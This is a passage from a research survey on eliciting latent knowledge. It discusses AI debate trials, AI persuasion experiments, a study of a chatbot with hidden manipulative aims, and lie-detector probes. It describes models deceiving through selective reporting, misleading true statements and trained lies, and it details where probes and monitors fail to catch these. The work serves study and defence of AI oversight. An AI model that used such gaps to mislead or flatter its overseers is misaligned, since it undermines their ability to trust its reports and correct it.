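In both studies, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes to explain the difference. With a single adviser, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the important quotations from a model defending the wrong answer. This is selective reporting, and a second debater has a strong incentive to supply the missing quotations. When judges of a debate went wrong, the honest model had usually argued weakly, often because it chose poor quotations.

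In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer in 140 sessions where the judge had started with the right one, and the judge switched in about half of them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced the same danger when one model defended a wrong answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

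Debate's advantage was less clear for sceptical judges. Their accuracy rose by seven points after a debate, as it did for the mainstream group, but it also rose by five points with a single adviser, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

Debate improved on unaided judgment by 28 points in the first study and by only seven in the second. The studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to say why the gains differed, but the quotation tool probably contributed. Khan and colleagues note that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported its answer, and the judge would have no way to detect this. In ELK terms, the tool was a sensor that neither debater could tamper with. The vault's owner would not have such a sensor if the plan under debate also controlled the log.

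Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy in the first study. In Khan and colleagues' non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident, particularly when they were more than 80% sure. An overseer who already has strong views may be bad at telling when her own verdict needs checking.

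### Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

Debaters will probably become more persuasive, which helps the judge only if the honest side gains more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If a model has rating E_right when it defends correct answers and E_wrong when it defends incorrect ones, the chance that the judge chooses correctly in a debate between two copies of it is

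1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right) / 400)).

A 200-point rating advantage for the correct side gives 76% accuracy. Accuracy stays at 76% if both ratings rise by 300 points, and improves only if the gap between them grows.

In the debate tournament, more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, so judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. However, the judges in these comparisons were language models. The researchers call the result weak evidence that the best possible debaters would reveal the truth. They had made the models more persuasive mostly by generating up to 16 arguments and choosing the best, without further training. The models' earlier training had also given them a tendency towards honesty, which a deceptive system might not share.

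Newer systems are much better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

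The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Practising against the AI and studying its replies did not significantly improve the debaters' results. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

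Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

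The truth of the claims mattered much less. Differences in the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were wrong.

These experiments suggest that making many claims quickly would help both sides of a debate about equally, but they don't show what would happen in one, because each participant talked to one persuader and the policy questions had no correct answer. Any advantage for the truth would have to come from the opponent's replies, and correcting a claim often takes longer than making it. If a false claim takes 15 words and a good rebuttal takes 50, a debater with 150 words can make ten false claims, but an opponent with the same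 limit can answer only three.

Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim solves this problem, as long as the honest side can find a claim that is clearly false. Length limits also help, and Khan and colleagues used them in all their debates. Whether persuasive skill favours the truth therefore seems to depend at least as much on the rules and the available evidence as on the debaters.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect an overseer who gives her verdict at the end of the conversation, when the effect is strongest.

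### A warning based on the agent's own plan

An overseer might also resist persuasion better if someone showed her how it worked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who wanted financial advice towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. Labels then marked its manipulative messages, and participants could open each label to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

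Without the labels, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 3.3 points with them. Participants who saw the labels confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often they disputed what it said or asked for something more specific, and in about 40% of their messages they didn't resist at all.

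The effect was large, but it depended on information that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming its tactic and hidden aim, and the interface took its labels from that plan. The researchers had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators (κ between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (κ of 0.35 to 0.49).

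An honest reporter might provide the information that the text alone did not. The experiment can therefore be used to estimate how much an overseer would gain from knowing what a manipulative system was planning. A debate opponent would be in a weaker position than the reporter, because it would normally have to infer the other side's tactics from the text, as the failed classifier did.

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study cannot show whether similar warnings would also make people reject good advice. It also cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the first notice. A general warning would not require access to the chatbot's plan, but an overseer who saw one before every conversation might soon ignore it.

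### What the best debate could leave out

Christiano and colleagues think ELK would remain unsolved even if debate and amplification worked perfectly. They imagine honest AI assistants that do research for the owner and explain everything they find. The owner could then recognize many tricks she would otherwise have missed and label those cases correctly for the reporter.

The predictor, however, learns through gradient descent rather than through research that people can follow. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Christiano and colleagues argue that this may produce some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than human-style science could. For example, training a system to explain why a protein folds in a certain way might take far more computation than training one only to predict the shape.

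If the assistants have roughly the same computing budget as the predictor, the owner may know less than the predictor does, even after hearing them debate. Training could then produce a human simulator that models a person as well informed as debate can make her, and it would still miss an attack that neither she nor her assistants understood.

Barnes and Christiano reach a similar conclusion from their experiments with people. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of that confidence comes from experience with many similar cases. Debate is good at testing chains of reasoning, but a model may know a great deal from this kind of experience.

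The same may be true of what a predictor knows about its overseer. After training on enough conversations, it might predict that a particular opening remark will make her approve a bad plan, even though no short explanation of the effect exists. An honest debater with access to that prediction could tell her that the remark would influence her, but she would have to trust the debater, because it could offer no argument she could check.

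## Reading a model's beliefs instead of trusting its answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee honest answers from AI systems. Without such a guarantee, the owner has good reason to examine what happens inside the model rather than take a debater's warning on trust, even if the debater is honest.

### What feedback cannot guarantee

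The proof uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable is a chance event, an agent's decision, or a utility, which represents what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Variables with such an arrow are observable for that decision, and all others are latent.

In the paper's main example, developers train an AI weather reporter on readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. No instrument records sunshine, though it affects the readings, so the developers can reward correct answers about temperature but not about sunshine. ELK concerns what is latent for the person asking. The AI may observe more than that person does, or make better use of the same data, as when a drone can interpret laser scans that its operator cannot read.

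An answer *y* to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

Pr_A(Y = *y* | what it observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = *ŷ* | what it observes), for every possible value *ŷ*.

Pr_A is the agent's own probability, which may be badly mistaken. A football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful. The definition also requires only a best guess, so a reporter that is 51% sure the diamond is there answers honestly with a plain "Yes".

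The proof restates, in terms of goals, why the direct translator and the human simulator perform equally well in training. If an evaluator is right in every training situation, an agent earns the same reward there for giving the true answer as for giving her answer, although the two goals conflict wherever she is wrong. A training method that doesn't favor one perfectly performing agent over another may therefore produce one that always gives her answer. If she instead makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent reproduces them.

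With perfect feedback, though, the theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a method that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a method that has some basis for choosing between agents that perform perfectly. Christiano and colleagues' idea of favouring reporters that can answer early in the predictor's computation was an attempt at such a method, and so is any method that inspects the model's internal activity.

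### When the answer changes the evaluator

The stronger result, about evaluators who make mistakes in training, assumes that an answer affects only the reward, which rules out persuasion. To illustrate with an example that is not in the paper, suppose we add a variable B for the evaluator's belief, with one arrow from the agent's answer to B and another from B to her evaluation. The agent can then get its reward by changing what she believes.

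Suppose the diamond is gone, and the footage has left the evaluator uneasy enough that she would guess so without being told. A human simulator reports that guess, which happens to be right. A third kind of reporter gives whichever answer she is most likely to accept after hearing it. If she would accept "It is gone" 70% of the time and "It is safe" with a reassuring explanation 95% of the time, this reporter tells her the diamond is safe. It is less accurate than the human simulator because it talks her out of a correct suspicion.

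If she can open the vault and check every training case, she accepts only true answers, and all three reporters earn full reward. The proof's central step requires only that two goals agree in training and disagree elsewhere, so it seems to apply to this case.

### How a probe finds a belief

A language model turns each word it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, such as the one that detected sleeper agents but missed Wen and colleagues' misleading programs, classifies these activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest kinds. Researchers average the activations from deceptive examples and from honest ones separately, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *w*. The probe multiplies each number in a new activation *h* by the matching number in *w*, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

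Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the honest examples average (1, 2) while the deceptive ones average (3, 1). Then *w* = (2, −1). The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5, so 2.5 is a natural threshold. A new activation of (2.8, 1.5) scores 5.6 − 1.5 = 4.1, so the probe flags it.

The probe responds to whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what the researchers intended. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a dispute over whether models have one general direction for truth. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, but a classifier trained on both kinds also worked on other topics.

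*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how badly a probe for a model's beliefs can fail. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and meets a user who is either an ally or a rival. The task requires it to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. If researchers fit a probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer and the required answer always match, so the probe may be detecting either. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. At the model's final layer, probes fitted on allies alone scored close to zero with rivals, which means they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

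If the overseer is right in every labelled case, a probe trained on her labels may read either what the model believes or what it expects her to believe, since both fit the labels. Access to the activations therefore isn't enough by itself to tell which one the probe reads.

### Early tests with known answers

To find out which of these a probe reads, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the usual signal is wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* provides cases where every measurement indicates a good outcome, and the detector has to tell real successes from tampering. It leaves training a policy and measuring success more directly to future work. Mallen and colleagues took another approach in 2023 with "quirky" models. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), researchers deliberately trained these models to behave inconsistently across contexts and used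 linear probes to extract truthfulness from them.

Both are fair tests of narrow elicitation because the hidden fact has a plain answer, but they don't test whether a true statement misled someone. In the vault example's terms, they cover the diamond and the camera but have no owner whose mind could change.

### Lie detectors and true statements

Tests of the newest lie detectors have to establish that the model is lying at all, a problem that the early tests mostly avoided. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They found limited evidence that most existing test models lied in this sense, so they trained 13 of their own.

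Some of these models hold a hidden belief about the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it answers that it has no information. This is close to an ideal case for ELK, because the model uses knowledge that it then denies having. On new tasks where gender mattered, the models built on the newer of two base models assumed the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time.

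Cooney and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. A probe that averages over the whole reply scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on models trained to lie, barely better than guessing. A new probe, which reads a model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?", fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only the lies that showed up in that reasoning.

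The first probe failed partly because its threshold, set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. Its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found an earlier threshold problem, caused by an error in the released code of a well-known 2025 probe. Correcting the error lowered the share of deception caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

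None of this work tests whether detectors catch statements that are true but misleading. Some of the trained models slant their advice, for example by praising the work of anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher, but the detectors only had to catch the model's false denial that it does this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) explicitly excludes misleading but true statements, and argues that detecting known falsehoods still catches many of the most salient kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also tested truthfulness in 2025, and reported that simply asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which its best technique raised only to 0.88. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines eight earlier probes, points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when it was in effect trained to detect lies.

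*AgentDecept* (2026) covers concealment and equivocation as well as falsification. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The detector for all three kinds caught 35.9% at the 2% setting. Most of the positive examples were falsifications, so the result is weak evidence about the other two kinds. Google's Gemini produced the deceptive runs, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore measures how a second model represents the text, not what Gemini believed when it wrote it.

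*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) provides the most direct test. Berger wrote three possible answers to each of 97 questions. When asked which industry Broadcom operates in, for example, a model could answer honestly ("semiconductors"), lie ("energy"), or mislead without saying anything false by answering that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8b 67 times, and Mistral-7b 22 times.

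Berger then trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and counted how many answers of each kind they flagged. Some probes learned from isolated statements and others from statements that answered a question in a short dialogue.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading non-falsehoods flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Isolated statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
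| Llama | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma | Isolated statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral | Isolated statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The probes trained on isolated statements miss about half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogue helps a good deal, and Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may pick up something about deceptiveness as well as falsity. A simpler explanation is that they detect answers that don't fit the question. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes what African predators hunt. A selective report to the vault's owner would be much more relevant, because "The plan passed inspection" is exactly the kind of answer she asked for, even if the inspection could not have found three of the faults.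 The probes also read each model's activations as it processed answers that Berger had written, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model that sets out to mislead.

A falsehood detector might still catch misleading truths indirectly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest interrogation: asking the model questions after the event and applying the detector to its answers. The owner could ask "Did you leave out anything that would have worried me?" and, if the model said "No", check whether it believed that answer. This is probably the best use of a lie detector against selective reporting. It works only if the model represents the omission as an omission and the owner's question is clear enough that an answer to it can be false.

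Developers could also widen this gap by training against the detector. The talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* describes using a detector to label examples for preference training. If the detector catches most deception, the resulting model is overwhelmingly honest. Berger's figures suggest that if it catches lies far more often than misleading truths, training might penalize the lies and leave many of the misleading truths as the safer way to win approval. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* predicts that omission and distorted reporting will matter more as models take on longer tasks, and describes both as harder to label and detect.

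### Approval for an unusual reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, another way to use a model's internals, which does not try to translate what the predictor believes. Researchers start with trusted cases, in which the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor arrives at that picture. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If the picture now depends on something else, such as a photograph over the lens, they flag the plan, even if nobody can identify what it depends on.

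This approach fits the list of tampered scenes in the 2021 report, where each scene looked normal only because someone had taken extra steps. It also suits the hardest kind of attack, which relies on physics that no human knows. But explaining a large network's predictions in this way is an unsolved research problem.

The same check could apply to the overseer's approval. In trusted cases, she approves because the diamond is safe, the evidence reflects this, and she draws the right conclusion. Imagine that researchers could change the predictor's internal record of the diamond to the opposite and let the rest of the computation run. In an ordinary case, the predicted chance of approval might drop from 97% to 5%. If the plan wins her over with flattery, it might stay at 97% whichever way they set the record. Her approval would then have lost its connection with the diamond. (This version requires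 finding the diamond in the predictor's variables, which is most of what a direct translator does. Christiano's proposal would avoid that step by comparing the whole pattern of causes.)

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide whether the owner would endorse the influence on reflection, only whether her approval has its usual cause. That question is much simpler, but it is not quite the one she cares about. If the trusted cases include an assistant whose pleasant manner slightly raises her confidence every time, then charm is part of the usual cause, and a plan that relies on more of it may pass. A new and excellent argument, however, is an unusual cause, so approval based on it may be flagged. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with the paperclip advertisement and ordinary air, where rarity failed to distinguish a trick from a condition people need.

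A lot therefore depends on the choice of trusted cases. Engineers can create these for a camera by removing everything they know could interfere with it, but for a person they would need a set of approvals that rested on good evidence and little else, and somebody would have to vouch for each one.

### Aiming at a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* accepts that the available evaluator is flawed and tries to keep the model from optimizing for her approval. Each training example describes the evaluator and how good she is. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training examples, hoping that the model has learned how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator's quality.

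In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum, and the model has to decide whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, where *s* measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its level. When *s* is 1.3, accepting a wrong sum earns more reward than rejecting it. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator who gives no credit for agreement.

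Models trained with these labels accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and stayed as sycophantic as the original model in the other three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing, labelled by slant, and then asked for the work of an "unbiased" writer. The responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model, which had never seen the slanted writing. The labels therefore offset part of the loss in even-handedness caused by the training.

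Below *s* = 1, the truthful answer earns the highest reward, so the training included many evaluators who rewarded honesty. If the levels were spread evenly, accepting a wrong sum would earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model that couldn't see the labels would have had no reason to give up flattery. The method works on the sums because the model could see the labels and had a clear pattern to extend. It may stop working in the cases that motivate ELK, where no evaluator on the scale can detect the attack and the model would have to extend the pattern to cases where nobody has ever given a correct reward.

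The developers must also know how good each evaluator was. In the experiment, they set *s* themselves. With a human overseer, someone would have to write "this rater had just spent an hour with a persuasive assistant" on the right examples, and developers have trouble finding out which examples those are. A model that responds to the label "a judge whom nobody has manipulated" might also learn to imitate people's idea of such a judge, which would make it an unusually good human simulator in ELK's terms. That could be an improvement for an owner whose main weakness is sycophancy, but the impossibility theorem would still apply.

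### Predicting a change of mind

Most definitions of deception involve causing a false belief. Berger therefore suggests a more direct target for a probe, the model's representation of what the listener believes, which could be compared with the model's own beliefs. He cites earlier evidence that language models represent other people's beliefs. In the vault example, this comparison might show that the model believes the diamond is lost but predicts that the owner will conclude it is safe, even if none of the model's statements are false.

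This requires a model that anticipates the effect of its words. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected relevant data by asking 1,035 people to seek everyday advice from GPT-4o over five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as selling something) or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that companies generally act in users' best interests.

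Tools that look for manipulation in the text barely predicted how far people shifted. Of nine scores from earlier frameworks, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The correlation for truthfulness was 0.004.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and its correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between people. Information about participants' backgrounds and personalities made little consistent difference. The correlation was highest, at 0.54 for GPT-4o, when the persuader had personal information and a harmful aim. It was between 0.18 and 0.34 when the persuader had personal information and a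 benign aim.

These results are modest. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, compared with nearly 16 for always predicting no change, since beliefs moved by that much on average in one direction or the other. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating, because a person who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise.

These results also concern a model reading a finished conversation. GPT-4o was both the persuader and the best forecaster, which suggests that it has some of the relevant knowledge, but nobody examined whether it used it while persuading. Researchers could train a probe on the persuader's activations before each reply and test whether it predicts the person's next rating better than the transcript does. They could then alter the activations that the probe reads. If changing the model's forecast of the listener makes it switch arguments, the forecast affects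 what the model says. If nothing changes, the model may have the information without using it, and an honest reporter would have much less to reveal about the model's purpose.

### A test of the human channel

In lie-detector tests, the experimenters know what is true, but there is usually no human listener. Shen and colleagues measured human beliefs but could not tell justified changes of mind from unjustified ones. A test of the human channel would need both a known truth and a measure of what the human believes, which experiments so far have not combined. It could pair each of two kinds of outcome with each of two kinds of influence, and use only cases that end in approval.

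| | Relevant evidence moves her belief | Something else moves her belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is good** | A sound test passes | The assistant flatters her or repeats itself |
| **The plan is bad** | A sound test passes by bad luck | The assistant shows her five clean log entries that it could have found for any plan |

Flattery, repetition and selected entries should each appear in both rows. A detector of bad outcomes has to separate the rows, while a detector of tampering with the observer has to separate the columns. Separating the columns is harder because the verdict is correct despite tampering in the top right and wrong without any in the bottom left. If researchers tested only the top left against the bottom right, a detector could score perfectly by detecting only the outcome. The ally-only probes failed because two explanations always occurred together in the same way.

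The row labels are easy to get in a simulated installation or vault, where the experimenters know what happened. Experimenters can calculate the column labels, because they control how often each message accompanies each outcome. They shouldn't rely on whether a message looks manipulative, because such judgments tracked actual shifts poorly. Suppose half of the plans are good, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. After a pass, a participant should be 80% confident that the plan is good. The assistant can find five clean entries for every plan, good or bad, so seeing them should leave the participant at 50%. If participants who see the entries also end up at 80%, that 30-point rise has no basis in the evidence. The same calculation covers lies, flattery and selected truths, and doesn't depend on what the model intended.

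Such a label describes a group rather than any one person. Individual shifts in Shen and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of about 22 points. To estimate the average shift in one cell to within 2 points with 95% confidence, researchers would need (1.96 × 22 / 2)² ≈ 465 people, or about 1,860 for all four cells, which is a large but affordable study.

The persuader should learn its tactics by training on approval, since detectors that work on prompted liars did badly on trained ones. Some kinds of influence should appear only in the final test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this with types of lie, and also excludes from the test set any statement used to train the probe. This experiment would likewise exclude plans and participants used in training. A detector that uses activations should also beat two baselines, a language model that reads only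 the transcript and simply asking the persuader what it left out.

Each approach should succeed on different cases. A truth probe should do well on outright lies but poorly on the clean log entries. A probe for the listener's beliefs should catch those entries when the model expects them to mislead. Mechanistic anomaly detection, with only the top-left cell as trusted cases, should accept the unlucky test and flag both cells on the right.

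Influence on values can't be included in the table. No test result can establish how much a person should come to prefer a replica, so researchers have no justified shift to subtract. They could reveal the hidden aim afterwards, as Shen and colleagues did, and ask participants whether they stand by their new preference. That would identify participants who feel tricked, but not those whose values had really changed.
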